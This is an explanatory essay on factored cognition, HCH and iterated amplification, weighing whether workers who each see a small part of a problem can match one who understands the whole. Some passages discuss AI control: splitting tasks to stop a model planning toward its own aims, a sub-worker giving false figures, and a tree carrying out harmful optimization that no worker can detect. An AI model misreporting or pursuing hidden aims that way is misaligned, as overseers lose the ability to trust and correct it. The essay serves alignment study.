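# Whether research-grade work needs someone who understands the whole problem

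## Dividing a problem among workers who each see a small part of it

Decomposition means dividing a task into sub-tasks and combining the results. Hospitals, newspapers and software companies depend on it, and the people doing each part usually have at least a rough idea of what the whole is for. Since about 2016, some researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems under human control and working for human ends, have studied a much more extreme version, in which the people or AI models doing the parts know almost nothing about the whole.

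A bounded worker is a person or AI model that has little time to work on one piece of a task and sees only a brief, which contains short instructions and some background. A full-context reasoner is one person or model that keeps the whole task and its history in view, like a mathematician three months into a proof. A shared record is anything outside a worker's head that later workers can consult, such as notes, outlines, code or proofs.

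### Factored cognition and HCH

Factored cognition is the hypothesis that complex thinking can be done by breaking it into small sub-tasks, each solvable without knowledge of the whole. Ought's *Factored Cognition*, a project page from the non-profit that named the hypothesis, introduces it with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes at a computer to answer a question and can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves. The copies also have 15 minutes each, but they run so fast that their answers come back at once. Each copy can then be given 100 assistants of its own. Three layers of this make just over a million helpers, none of whom has time to learn an unfamiliar branch of physics. The question is which tasks, if any, stay out of reach however many layers are added.

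Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and later a board member of Ought, had described the limit of this process in 2016. In his description, a person has a machine that answers every question exactly as that person would if they had the same machine to consult. The person can therefore consult a copy of themselves, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. He called this HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". Nobody can run HCH, but Christiano proposed it as a precise way to specify a person's considered judgment, which real systems might approximate. A finite version needs a budget, so each worker gets a fixed number of calls to other workers and decides how many to pass down with each sub-question.

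### Iterated amplification

A tree of a million people would be hopeless as a product. Iterated amplification is a training method that aims to get the tree's answers without running the tree. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, set out the cycle, which in outline goes like this:

1. A person receives a question and puts sub-questions to several copies of the current AI model.
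2. The person reads the sub-answers and writes an answer to the original question.
3. The developers train the model to predict that final answer directly from the question.
4. The improved model takes over as the helper, and the cycle repeats.

At first the model answers at random, so it learns only the easy answers that the person can give without its help. Once the model can supply those answers, the person can use them to answer slightly harder questions, which the model then learns too. The person and the model together stay slightly more capable than the model alone, and the model keeps learning from their combined answers.

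*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to denote a human answering questions with access to a model M. Training makes M₁ imitate Amp(M₀), M₂ imitate Amp(M₁), and so on, so each round adds a level to the tree that the model imitates. If the process ever converged with perfect imitation, the model would satisfy M = Amp(M), which is the definition of HCH.

Dividing the problem does not have to be efficient. Christiano and colleagues conceded that solving the pieces of an interesting problem independently can be much less efficient, but if ten copies of a model working together do even 10% better than one copy alone, the model can still learn from the group's answers. The finished model also does not have to work the way the tree did. They discard the tree after training, and they expected that the model might learn shortcuts that treat a problem holistically.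 The finished model could well reason with the full context in view, but everything it learned by this route came from answers that a divided group was able to reach.

The 2018 experiments covered five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path between two points in a network of 64, and used a hand-written algorithm in place of a person. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It used tens of thousands of example decompositions, while the ordinary method used tens of millions of labelled answers. Christiano and colleagues wrote that these results do not show whether people can divide interesting real-world tasks.

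### A question split two levels deep

Arithmetic is the easiest case. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes a worker who is asked "What is 351 × 5019?" and asks two others for 300 × 5019 and 50 × 5019. Another worker adds the results to the remaining 5019 and gets 1,761,669. The worker who computes 300 × 5019 can do it just as well without knowing why anyone wants the number.

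Christiano and colleagues sketch a harder case, which is deciding which of two designs for a city's public transit system is better. A trimmed version with three sub-questions at each node takes thirteen workers. The paper does not expand the third branch, so the sub-questions given for that branch here are only illustrative.

- **Compare the usefulness of the two designs.** Which routes and groups of riders does each serve well or badly? How much capacity will each have, and how much use will it get? How fast and how reliable will each be?
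- **Compare the total cost.** What will construction cost? What will maintenance cost over time? What are the non-financial costs, such as disruption to the city?
- **Search for risks.** What could go wrong during construction? What could go wrong in operation? What could make the demand forecasts wrong?

The plans may run to hundreds of pages. Ought's answer to that is a pointer, a reference that a worker can pass along unopened or open one part at a time. Three of the thirteen workers would then have these views:

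| Worker | Sees | Does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the tree | The original question and three answers, on usefulness, cost and risk | The nine lower questions and their answers, except for what the middle workers pass on |
| Usefulness | "Compare the usefulness of the two designs" and the answers to its own three sub-questions | The original question, and anything from the cost and risk branches |
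| Speed and reliability | Its single question and whichever pages of the plans it opens | The questions and answers of the other twelve workers |

Suppose the first design saves money by running one stretch on a single track. The construction worker counts the saving and reports that the design is cheaper. The single track will also cause delays, but the reliability worker learns of it only by happening to open the right page. If that worker misses that page, the top worker receives a lower price and an ordinary forecast of delays, with nothing in either answer to show that the lower price comes with extra delays.

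A careful division can allow for interactions between the parts. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a plain-language account of the same research, gives the example of defending a computer network. One sub-question covers attacks on the servers, another covers attacks on the routers, and a third covers how the two kinds of attack might interact. The worker on the third must be given the answers to the first two. Someone also has to think of asking the third question, and the standing objection to this approach is that only a person who already has the whole problem in mind would know to ask it.

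### Trees, relays and teams with a leader

Discussions of divided work often conflate three arrangements that differ in what a worker can see. The transit example is a tree of isolated workers. They communicate only by passing questions and answers up and down the branches, and most never learn what the original problem was.

In a relay, workers take turns on the same problem. Each reads the full problem and the notes so far, works until time runs out, and leaves notes for a successor. A relay worker can see the whole problem but may not have time to absorb it. Ought built a web app for each of these two arrangements and ran experiments with both. AI agents now often have to work in relay because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. In a post that VentureBeat quoted, the AI company Anthropic wrote that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". The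 usual fix is a shared record. For long scientific runs of its model Claude, Anthropic advises keeping a progress file that lists completed tasks, known limitations, and failed approaches with the reasons they failed. Without a record of failed approaches, later sessions try them again.

In a team under a lead agent, the lead divides the task, briefs the workers, combines their results and keeps track of the whole task. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes one such team. Its lead agent reads the user's request, saves a plan to memory and starts several subagents, which search separately and return condensed findings. The lead then decides whether to commission more. It reads the subagents' findings but not all the pages behind them. Still, it has the overall question and information about how the work has gone so far, which no worker at the bottom of a tree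 has.

Anthropic's engineers also found that subagents need detailed briefs. At first the lead agent wrote short ones, such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent studied the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The engineers concluded that a brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries.

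The differences affect how to interpret evidence. If a relay fails because the notes were unreadable, we learn little about trees. A good result from a team under a lead agent is weak support for factored cognition, because the lead agent was keeping track of the whole problem. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) presents MAKER, a system that cuts a task into minimal steps and gives each to a separate call of the same language model. MAKER solved the puzzle Towers of Hanoi this way, but a known rule fixes every move in that puzzle, so dividing it was easy. Success on a harder task would be cleaner support for factored cognition. A more general version of MAKER has AI agents propose ways to split a task in two and vote on the proposals, which comes closer to the hard part of deciding how to divide the task.

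### Why safety researchers want small steps

One reason to divide a problem this way is that people can check each step. Ought's *Factored Cognition* primer of 2022 places machine-learning systems on a spectrum between outcome-based systems, which developers train as a whole on their final results, and process-based systems, in which people supervise the individual steps of reasoning. A city official who cannot tell a good 300-page transit plan from one that merely looks good may still be able to check whether a comparison with similar construction projects is fair.

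The other motive is to make it harder for an AI model to plan toward an aim of its own. A model that sees a whole project and works on it for months has the information and the opportunity to do so. A model that gets one sub-question and a few minutes has much less of both. It can give a false figure for maintenance costs, but it cannot easily steer the choice of design, because it has not been told that there is a choice.

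Neither protection is complete. Ought warns in its taxonomy that every worker may act sensibly on what it sees while the computation as a whole goes wrong, and that some failures may go unnoticed because no one can see the whole. It proposes letting a worker call up a record of the entire tree and set other workers to examine it. Ought admits that this may be circular, because making sense of a huge computation in small pieces is probably hard for the same reasons as solving any complex problem that way. Copies of one model can also share a blind spot, so checking one copy's work with another catches less than it seems to. With iterated amplification, the steps open to inspection are those that produced the training answers, not the finished model's internal computation.

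### Why the method has to keep up

A safe method that does worse work may go unused. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano considered a company that could run better by acting on the outputs of an AI system, but with some probability of catastrophe each year. He argued that people willing to accept that trade will outcompete the others and end up determining what happens. A divided system therefore has to perform nearly as well as an undivided one, at a similar cost.

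The factored cognition hypothesis, as Christiano described it to Filan, allows for "a very large slowdown", so it would still hold if one good answer took a billion workers. Iterated amplification is supposed to remove the slowdown afterwards by training one fast model on what the slow group produces. Systems that divide up each problem as they solve it can't remove the extra work this way. Anthropic reported that its multi-agent systems use about fifteen times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as an ordinary chat, against about four times for a single agent, and that only valuable tasks justify the expense.

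Christiano also named a limit that no amount of computation removes. The question "What is the height of the Eiffel Tower?" does not break down into simpler questions, so someone has to look up the answer. Neural networks learn many such facts in training, along with skills that are hard to put into words, such as recognising that a certain curve in an image usually belongs to a book. A group of people reasoning from a brief has neither, so Christiano proposed adding a reference manual, which a training process would write and the workers would take on trust. He thought that text could hold only part of what a network learns.

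The question is whether bounded workers, with briefs and shared records but no full-context reasoner among them, can do research, design large systems and write long documents as well as a full-context reasoner can. These tasks seem to require holistic understanding, which means grasping how the parts of a problem bear on one another well enough to answer new questions that involve several parts. The workers might succeed because the tasks require less of that understanding than people suppose, or because the understanding can exist across many workers and their records without any one worker having it. If they cannot succeed, this kind of work needs someone who sees the whole problem, and safety has to come from something other than limiting what each worker knows.

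## The argument that someone must hold the whole problem

The case against dividing research among bounded workers starts from the difference between knowing many facts about a problem and understanding it. A student could memorise every figure in a transit plan and still not know how the timetable would change if the city bought fewer trains.

### What it takes to understand a whole problem

Knowledge can come in isolated pieces. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), a person can know that it is raining but know very little about why it is raining or when it will stop. Understanding involves seeing how things connect. Mechanics who understand engines can make sense of one they have never seen before and anticipate how changing one part will affect the others.

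The philosopher Alison Hills treats understanding as a set of abilities, which she calls "cognitive control". Someone might accept on a friend's word that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy, but on Hills's account they may still not understand why giving is right. They would also need to be able to follow another person's explanation of the link between the two claims, explain it in their own words, and draw the right conclusion when the facts are a little different. Stephen Grimm adds that someone who understands a structure can also tell which changes will make no difference elsewhere. In a large project, this saves a great deal of work, because that person doesn't have to examine most of the other parts when one changes.

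Holistic understanding is this kind of control over how all the parts of a problem affect one another. It can be tested with a question that nobody has already answered in the plans or notes, and that no single part of the problem contains enough information to settle. For example, if the city chooses the single-track transit design and then decides to buy a third fewer trains, will delays get better or worse? The plans cover the train order and the single track in different chapters. Someone who understands the design can work out that fewer trains mean fewer waits, because trains on a single track have to wait for each other, but also that each late train now leaves a longer gap for the riders behind it.

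The test measures how well people answer rather than how confident they feel, which is useful because people often overrate their understanding. The psychologist Frank Keil found that many people wrongly think they know how a helicopter gets its lift or how pedals drive a bicycle. A project leader who claims to understand the whole design could be making the same mistake. The test can also show partial understanding, since a director may answer broad questions about cost and schedule but fail a detailed one about signalling. A group can take the test as easily as a person can, so it does not assume that only an individual can pass.

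Some philosophers doubt that understanding needs any special ability. Emily Sullivan argues that ordinary knowledge takes ability too. For example, to know that a traffic light is red, a person must be able to tell if it is a different colour. If Sullivan is right, knowing and understanding may differ only in degree, and a worker with enough well-chosen facts might accomplish a lot. The test works whether or not she is right.

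### Whether the holder can write it down

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, we can recognise a familiar face among thousands but usually cannot say how. Polanyi thought that scientists depend on the same kind of tacit knowledge when they sense that a problem is promising. An experienced researcher may be able to pass the test above but not to write instructions that would let a newcomer pass it.

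A person's grasp of a problem might therefore fail to fit in a brief for two reasons. It may be too long. A designer might be able to explain every interaction in a system, but only in 400 pages that take a month to read. Or part of it may be impossible to put into words, in which case a longer brief won't help and the newcomer needs examples and practice. Philosophers disagree about how common the second case is. Linda Zagzebski ties understanding to the ability to give reasons. A chicken-sexer can know the sex of a chick without being able to give any reasons, but it would be odd to say that someone understands the US Civil War if they can't explain any of it. Grimm holds that understanding, like knowledge, can be inarticulate.

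A related dispute is whether one person can give another understanding just by telling them something. Someone who knows that a train arrives at 4:15 can pass on that knowledge by saying so, but a teacher who explains how type 2 diabetes works can't be sure the students will understand it as the teacher does. Hills argues that this is because understanding is an ability, and abilities are hard or impossible to pass on in words. Grimm's counterexample, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a person who arrives late for a meeting and says "traffic". That one word seems to convey the whole explanation, because the listener already knows about roads, cars and rush hours.

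So how much a brief can convey depends on who reads it. This strengthens the proposals for dividing work among copies of one person or one AI model, since the copies start with the same background and a few lines can remind them of a lot of it. The shared background helps less with details specific to the project, since a new copy won't know, for example, why the team gave up on last month's design.

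### The premises

With holistic understanding defined, the standing objection to factored cognition can be set out as four premises:

1. Research-grade decisions turn on interactions between the parts of a problem.
2. Those decisions go well only if one mind holds the interacting parts together.
3. That mind's grasp of the problem does not fit in a short brief.
4. A bounded worker has only its brief.

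These decisions include which line of research to drop, where to put the boundary between two components, and what else in a long document has to change when one of its claims turns out to be false. If all four premises are true, no bounded worker can make such decisions well, so a group made up only of bounded workers has no one who can.

Counting gives some support to the claim about interactions. Ten parts have 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairwise interactions. If two workers take five parts each, each worker sees the 10 interactions within their own group, but neither sees both sides of the 25 interactions between the groups. Dividing the parts into smaller groups leaves even more interactions between groups.

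| Division | Pairwise interactions | Inside a group | Between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 parts in 2 groups of 5 | 45 | 20 | 25 (56%) |
| 10 parts in 5 groups of 2 | 45 | 5 | 40 (89%) |
| 10 parts, one worker each | 45 | 0 | 45 (100%) |
| 100 parts in 10 groups of 10 | 4,950 | 450 | 4,500 (91%) |

Dividing a problem separates a larger share of the interactions among three parts than of those between two. Ten parts have 120 possible sets of three, and if the parts are divided into two groups of five, 100 of those sets include parts from both groups.

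These are counts of possible interactions, though, and many will not matter. If a problem has a dozen important interactions and eleven fall inside the groups, workers in different groups need to ask each other only one well-chosen question. Good managers and engineers try to divide work this way. But someone has to know which interactions matter before choosing where to divide it, and people usually learn that by working on the problem.

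### One head for the laser, the chip and the algorithm

The physicist Steven Byrnes has described working across a whole problem in his last engineering job before he moved into AI safety research. He often sketched a project's algorithms, worked out its link budget (the tally of signal strength gained and lost between transmitter and receiver), read specification sheets for lasers and FPGAs (reprogrammable chips), and pinned down what the users needed. He was not the best person at any of these tasks, but he did them all because the best solution to a laser problem was sometimes a different algorithm, and a chip problem sometimes went away once someone realised that the users' requirements were not quite what the team had thought.

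A worker with the brief "find a laser that meets this specification" would look for a better laser. Nothing in the brief would suggest that the specification could change, and a worker who suspected this would have no way to judge how much work a new algorithm would take.

Byrnes accepts that ten people can design a better and more complex device than any one of them could alone. In his experience they do this by constantly explaining things to one another, until their understandings of the task overlap heavily. They have to, because each person's simplified description of their own part always leaves out something that someone else needs. He expects a project would collapse if it replaced the ten people with a hundred who each spent a tenth of the time.

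Byrnes's experience is good evidence that important decisions involve several parts of a problem, but weaker evidence that one person must understand every part. In his account, ten people with overlapping knowledge succeed, though possibly none of them could answer every test question about the device. His experience does count against a team whose members each know only a small part and never talk to each other.

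Byrnes has also compared factored cognition to a meeting at which each person presents a report and then leaves. In an ordinary meeting, someone who tried an idea last week without success can sit quietly for an hour and speak up when a colleague proposes it. Nobody could have asked for that information in advance, because nobody knew it would matter. He thinks a single mind works much like an ordinary meeting. A programmer can get by with the rough rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and Mac because they will remember the exceptions when the code contains a file path or a system call.

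This matters for briefs because whoever writes one has to guess which facts will become relevant. Shared records weaken the premise that a worker has only its brief. That premise is true by design in a tree of isolated workers, but not in a relay, and even in a tree a brief can include pointers to other records. A worker might then learn from a note, rather than from the colleague at the meeting, that an approach failed last week. But the worker still has to suspect that there is something to look up, and reading takes time. If workers read everything before they start, they are no longer bounded workers.

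### Yudkowsky's challenge and Christiano's replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, made the best-known version of this objection in March 2018. MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* presents his criticism with Paul Christiano's comments between the paragraphs. Christiano had asked him to name a bottleneck that a system of small, short-lived workers could not get past.

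Yudkowsky answered by imagining a group of identical workers who each run for at most one day in total. They are smart, but they start out knowing only concrete arithmetic and can get only as far as understanding algebra by the end of the day. He asked how such a group could invent Hessian-free optimization.

Hessian-free optimization is a way of training neural networks. Ordinary training adjusts each number in the network according to the slope of the error. Training can take better steps if it also uses the curvature, which is how fast the slope changes. But the full table of curvatures, the Hessian, has a trillion entries for a network with a million adjustable numbers. The method calculates the table's effect on one direction at a time, without writing the table out. Inventing it takes someone who sees that curvature would help, that the table is too big, and that the procedure for choosing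 a step works without the full table.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that Hessian-free optimization was already out of fashion by 2018, but he chose it because it has no simple everyday metaphor. A worker could get some idea of a second derivative by thinking of acceleration, but a comparison like that would not be enough for anyone to use Hessian-free optimization in a design. Even if a good comparison existed, someone who did not understand calculus would be very unlikely to think of it. The workers would need to write each other textbooks that can be read in a day with time left to work.

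Yudkowsky ruled out one way around this argument, which is to have people run a program by hand. A Turing machine is a simple device that reads and writes symbols by fixed rules and can run any computer program. People can follow such rules too, so a large enough group could run a program capable of inventing the method. The workers would then have the role of "an immortal dog that's been trained to operate a Turing machine", and the group would produce the invention without any worker understanding it.

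Christiano had described to Yudkowsky an arrangement of people who live for a single day and route one another's phone numbers, none of whom has any idea of the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which a person who speaks only English follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters and produces sensible replies in Chinese. Yudkowsky accepts that the whole room understands Chinese, but he argues that the person inside cannot express their own taste in restaurant orders. Similarly, good and careful workers can apply their goodness only to what they understand. If the system is using Hessian-free optimization for something harmful, workers who do not understand the method cannot tell.

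Christiano partly agreed, and did not claim that a system is safe because its parts are. He thought danger comes from particular kinds of optimization. His plan was to start with weak agents that do no such optimization, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without introducing it, and repeat. He accepted that well-meaning agents could still carry out dangerous optimization collectively, and that "then we're back to square one". He saw the question of whether a group can avoid this while becoming more capable as a disagreement about "the decomposability of cognitive work".

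Christiano conceded that amplification cannot be more capable than a person given arbitrarily long to think. He did not consider this a strong objection, because he expected that people who each had only a short time would still eventually converge on good enough answers. Yudkowsky doubted that they would. AlphaGo, the Go program that Christiano used as a model, could measure its progress by who won, but a network that only thought longer about each move, with no outside score, would get only as good as its own judgment allowed.

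Christiano's most direct answer was that they should "actually run the experiment". He wanted the two of them to find simple, concrete tasks on which their intuitions differed, because developing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018. He also believed that the right kind of system could do things he thought looked even harder than inventing the method.

They were closer on how much slowdown was acceptable. Yudkowsky said he would start to take a practical interest in a scheme with a slowdown of about 20 to 1, if it met other conditions, but not in one with a slowdown of a million to 1. Christiano was stricter and thought "even a 10x slowdown is almost totally doomed". He meant how much slower the finished system would be than its competitors, not the slowdown of the tree that supplies its training answers.

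Christiano never showed how workers limited to one day each would divide up the invention, so the challenge as stated went unanswered. But it is a severe test. The one-day limit came from the training method, because developers could not collect enough examples if each one took a person a month. Yudkowsky stipulated that the workers did not know calculus, and he allowed that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos could do well. An AI model that learned calculus in training starts far ahead of these workers. The remaining difficulty for such a model is with ideas that are new to everyone, which training could not have supplied and which some worker still has to explain to the next.

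### What companies show

In 2022 the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued that ordinary companies already show how badly people divide intellectual work, so nobody needed to wait for experiments. He acknowledged that the piece was a deliberately one-sided rant. Most of his evidence came from business, although he also cited a relay experiment by Ought.

One of Wentworth's examples is a contract. A business owner knows what they want but little about law, while a lawyer knows the law but little about the business. Wentworth expects a business owner who is also an expert in contracts to produce a much better contract than the two of them together. He had seen the same difference between product designers who could write code and those who had to explain what they wanted to an engineer. These problems are old and a general solution would be worth a lot of money, yet nobody seems to have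 one. He thinks this is because good interfaces are scarce. An interface is the boundary between two pieces of work and whatever has to pass across it. In his view, people are bad at finding new, clean ones.

Wentworth agreed that companies get far more done than individuals, an obvious objection to the argument, but said that this is the wrong comparison. A hundred people can match one person's month of work by having one of them do it, but factored cognition requires them to match it with no one doing a large share. He also agreed that some problems divide well, as in assembly lines and competitive markets. But a safety plan that keeps splitting every problem into sub-problems requires nearly all of them to divide, and a single important one that doesn't could ruin the plan.

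Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI safety, thought that Wentworth was too quick to apply lessons from companies to HCH. Real employees have different interests, even when most of them are consciously trying to help. They are also expensive, so firms economise on them, whereas HCH could add coordinators for free. As Dai understood the economics of the firm, most inefficiency in its models comes from conflicting interests, and much of it would vanish if everyone wanted the same thing. Dai was himself sceptical of HCH, but he objected that Wentworth had not explained why shared goals and unlimited free labour would not be enough.

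Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups of about 20 people where almost everyone was working toward the same goal, and they still had many coordination problems. He said much of the difficulty is getting information to the person who needs it. Another participant described a shared house during the pandemic, where the residents had spent hours each week negotiating what each of them could do. They then let everyone do as they liked and pay the house a dollar per microcovid, a one-in-a-million chance of catching the disease. Although they trusted one another completely, the price saved them most of the negotiation, because nobody had to learn the details of anyone else's life to make a sensible trade. Dai replied that such laborious work might not matter in HCH, where labour is free.

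Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, named further differences. Copies of one AI model have less office politics than a human staff. Designers can work out an elaborate cooperation procedure once and give it to every copy, while a company has to train each employee. Iterated amplification can also involve far more workers than a company. If every worker can ask two sub-questions, a hundred rounds approximate a tree of about 2¹⁰⁰ workers, or roughly a million trillion trillion.

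Wentworth accepted the point about procedures, and said that if so much depends on them, people should be testing them now. He did not accept the point about size, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. His explanation for this does not assume bad motives. If a worker deep in the tree returns a false but alarming claim instead of an answer, the workers above may pass it on because it sounds urgent. In an enormous tree, many such claims will arise, and the ones that reach the top will be those that workers are most likely to pass on.

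Shah conceded that adding copies helps only if a group of copies with 15 minutes each does at least slightly better than one copy with 15 minutes. Each man expected a small team of his own copies to beat one person. Shah also expected many copies to do well, as long as they had time to get used to a procedure and improve it. Wentworth thought his copies would do well mainly because they would not use very many of themselves.

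Wentworth argued that free labour cannot solve the problem of identifying experts. A person who cannot tell a real expert from a convincing fake probably cannot tell who would be a good judge of experts either, so hiring more judges only repeats the problem. Similarly, if the person at the top puts the question badly, no one lower down can know what they meant. Another respondent suggested giving the whole question to many teams, which would ask about ambiguities, criticise one another and spend over 99% of their effort on checking. Wentworth replied that a question written in English is already an imperfect stand-in for what the asker wants. Software engineers often build the wrong thing even after managers explain the entire problem.

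That last example counts against delegation in general more than against dividing the work. The engineers had the whole problem as their manager described it, and an AI model with the full context could make the same mistake working for the same manager. The contract example has a similar weakness, since a single AI lawyer doing all the work would not be the business owner either. The evidence from companies better supports the claims that clean divisions are hard to find and that keeping people informed takes a lot of effort when the divisions are poor. But companies' workers are not identical and must be paid, so this evidence cannot settle what HCH could do with no limit on its size.

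### Three conclusions the premises might support

Critics of factored cognition sometimes move between three conclusions, which need different evidence.

The strongest version of the argument is that some research-grade tasks cannot be done by dividing them among bounded workers, however many there are and however long they take. A failed experiment with 50 people does little to establish this, because 5,000 people with a better procedure might succeed. The claim needs an argument about the limits of what small steps can compute, or about knowledge that cannot be recorded.

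A more modest conclusion is that dividing the work works but is too inefficient to compete. Byrnes's case of a hundred hurried engineers and most of Wentworth's examples suggest this. It can be tested by comparing divided and undivided work on the same task with the same budget.

The remaining possibility is that division succeeds only by having the workers run a procedure that none of them understands. This is Yudkowsky's worry about the Turing machine, and good results don't relieve it, since a tree could design an excellent transit system at a reasonable price and still be a Chinese Room Bureaucracy. The important questions are whether the workers' own judgment affects the outcome and whether anyone can find out why the system chose as it did. Some philosophers and AI researchers reply that a system can understand what none of its parts do. Yudkowsky grants this of the Chinese room but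 is not reassured, because the workers cannot check the system's understanding against their own values if they do not share it.

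## What theory says about computing in small steps

The Turing machine, the rule-following device from Yudkowsky's challenge, poses a problem for the claim that some research is beyond any number of bounded workers, however long they take. Alan Turing described it in the 1930s as an endless tape of cells with a head that reads one cell at a time. The head has a fixed number of possible states. At each step, a table of rules determines which symbol it writes, which direction it moves and its next state, based on its current state and the symbol it reads.

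### A worker who sees one symbol

A universal Turing machine can run any program written on its tape. One of the smallest known has 15 states and two symbols, so its table of rules covers 30 combinations and fits on a page. A relay of people could replace the machine's head. Each person would get the table, the current state and one symbol, carry out one rule, and leave a note of the next state and the next cell to read. None of them would need to know what the computation is for. The relay could therefore do any research that a computer program could do, including any that an AI model could do with the full context in view.

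In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) built such a relay from calls to a language model. On its own, a model that reads only a limited amount of text is no more powerful than a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape. Schuurmans gave Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B an external memory and some simple code to carry text back and forth. Each prompt held the rules for one state and the current symbol. Only a small number of different prompts could occur, so Schuurmans could check the model's answer to each one, and the combined system reproduced the 15-state machine exactly. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) removes the need for the outside code. It proves that a system of rules that reads two symbols at a time can imitate any Turing machine, and it reduces the 15-state machine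 to 2,027 such rules.

This contradicts the premise that the interacting parts of a problem must come together in one mind, at least as a claim about every possible procedure, because they can come together in a shared record on the tape. The impossibility claim therefore depends heavily on the premise that a bounded worker has only its brief to work from. Without the external memory, Schuurmans's model is just a finite automaton.

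### Who writes the program, and what running it costs

Someone still has to supply the program. Schuurmans wrote all the prompts before the machine started. A relay looking for a better transit system would need a program that designs transit systems, and anyone who could write that program would have little need for the relay. The workers could carry out an AI model's calculations by hand, but then the research would come from the model, and Yudkowsky's complaint about workers who merely run a program would fully apply.

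Computing in small steps can also be extremely slow. Suppose the tape holds two lists of a million bits, one after the other, and the task is to check whether they are the same. The obvious method is to read the first bit of one list, move a million cells to the first bit of the other, compare them, then move back and repeat for each remaining bit. That takes about two trillion moves. A relay that made one move per second would need more than 60,000 years.

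So the Turing machine rules out only the strongest of the objection's three conclusions. To judge whether divided work is too inefficient to compete, we need results that measure the resources it uses.

### Questions that fit in a brief and questions that don't

Communication complexity, a field that Andrew Yao started in 1979, studies how much workers have to tell each other. Two workers each hold half of the input and want to answer a question about the whole. They can compute for as long as they like, and only the bits they exchange are counted. A proven minimum number of bits therefore holds however clever the workers are, which makes it a good test of the premise that an understanding of the whole problem can't be conveyed in a short brief.

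Suppose two workers, Alice and Bob, each have a list of a million bits and need to find out whether the lists are identical. If they must always be right, they have to exchange about a million bits in the worst case. Tim Roughgarden explains why in his lecture notes, *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015). If the workers had the same conversation when both held list x as when both held a different list y, they would also have it when Alice held x and Bob held y, because neither could tell the difference. They would then wrongly conclude that the lists were identical. Every possible list therefore needs its own conversation, and telling that many conversations apart takes a million bits.

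If the workers accept a tiny risk of error, they can exchange far fewer bits. They agree beforehand on a random selection of positions. Alice counts the 1s in her list at those positions and sends one bit to say whether the count is odd or even, and Bob checks whether his own count is the same in that respect. Identical lists always match. Lists that differ anywhere fail to match half the time, because adding or removing one position where they differ switches the result between match and mismatch. For example, let Alice have 1011 and Bob 1001. A selection of positions 1 and 3 exposes the difference, since Alice counts two 1s and Bob counts one. Positions 1 and 4 miss it, since both count two. With 40 independent selections, the chance that different lists match every time is 1 in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. Alice sends only 40 bits in total, even if each list is a billion bits long.

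Now let each list mark which of a million items a worker has, and ask whether the two workers have any item in common. In 1992 Kalyanasundaram and Schnitger, and Razborov in a separate paper, proved that the total length of the workers' messages must grow in proportion to the length of the list, even if they use randomness and may be wrong a third of the time. In Razborov's hard cases, each worker has a quarter of the items, and they share either one item or none. Small sets need less communication, because a worker with only a thousand items can name each of them in 20 bits, or 20,000 bits in all.

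Both kinds of question could come up in planning a very large rail network. Two teams can check that they are using the same version of the plans by comparing a short code. But suppose one worker has the list of track sections that close at night for maintenance, and another has the list of sections that the night trains need. If both lists are long, the workers can't reliably find out whether any section is on both by exchanging only a short message.

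That limit comes from dividing the files by subject. A thousand workers could instead each take a thousandth of the track, check its closures against its timetable, and report one bit for clash or no clash. Together they would still read both lists in full, but nobody would see more than a small part, and the worker at the top would receive only a thousand bits. The overlap result therefore applies when a division gives the two sides of an interaction to different workers. To avoid that, whoever divides the work must know in advance which kind of clash to look for.

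Communication complexity also shows how much it helps if workers can ask questions. Suppose Alice has a million-bit list and Bob needs one entry from it, but Alice doesn't know which. If only Alice may speak, the length of her message has to grow in proportion to the list. If Bob may speak first, he can name the position in about 20 bits and she can answer with one. Someone writing a brief for workers who can't ask questions is in the same position as Alice when only she may speak. So workers who can query a shared record may be able to manage a project that is far too complicated for any short brief. They have to know what to ask for, though, which was Byrnes's point about the colleague who speaks up at the meeting.

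### When each answer decides the next question

Sometimes the number of exchanges matters more than their length. The standard example is pointer chasing. *Communication complexity of pointer chasing via the fixed-set lemma* (Viola, 2025) defines it with two arrays of n numbers, one held by Alice and the other by Bob. Each number gives a position in the other person's array. They start with the first number in Alice's array, go to the position it gives in Bob's, follow the number there back to Alice's, and continue for k steps.

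With k rounds of messages this is easy, because each round only has to pass on one position. For arrays of a million numbers and a chain of ten steps, that means ten positions of 20 bits each, or 200 bits. *Pointer Chasing with Unlimited Interaction* (2025) shows that with one round fewer, the minimum rises to the order of n/k, here something like 100,000 bits, even if the workers use randomness. *A Tight Lower Bound on Distributed Random Walk Computation* (2011) describes an earlier result by Nisan and Wigderson, that workers who are one round short can do essentially no better than have Alice send Bob everything she knows. Researchers have used pointer chasing to prove limits in many areas, and *Gadgetless Lifting Beats Round Elimination* (2024) lists among them distributed computing and the transformer, the design behind most language models.

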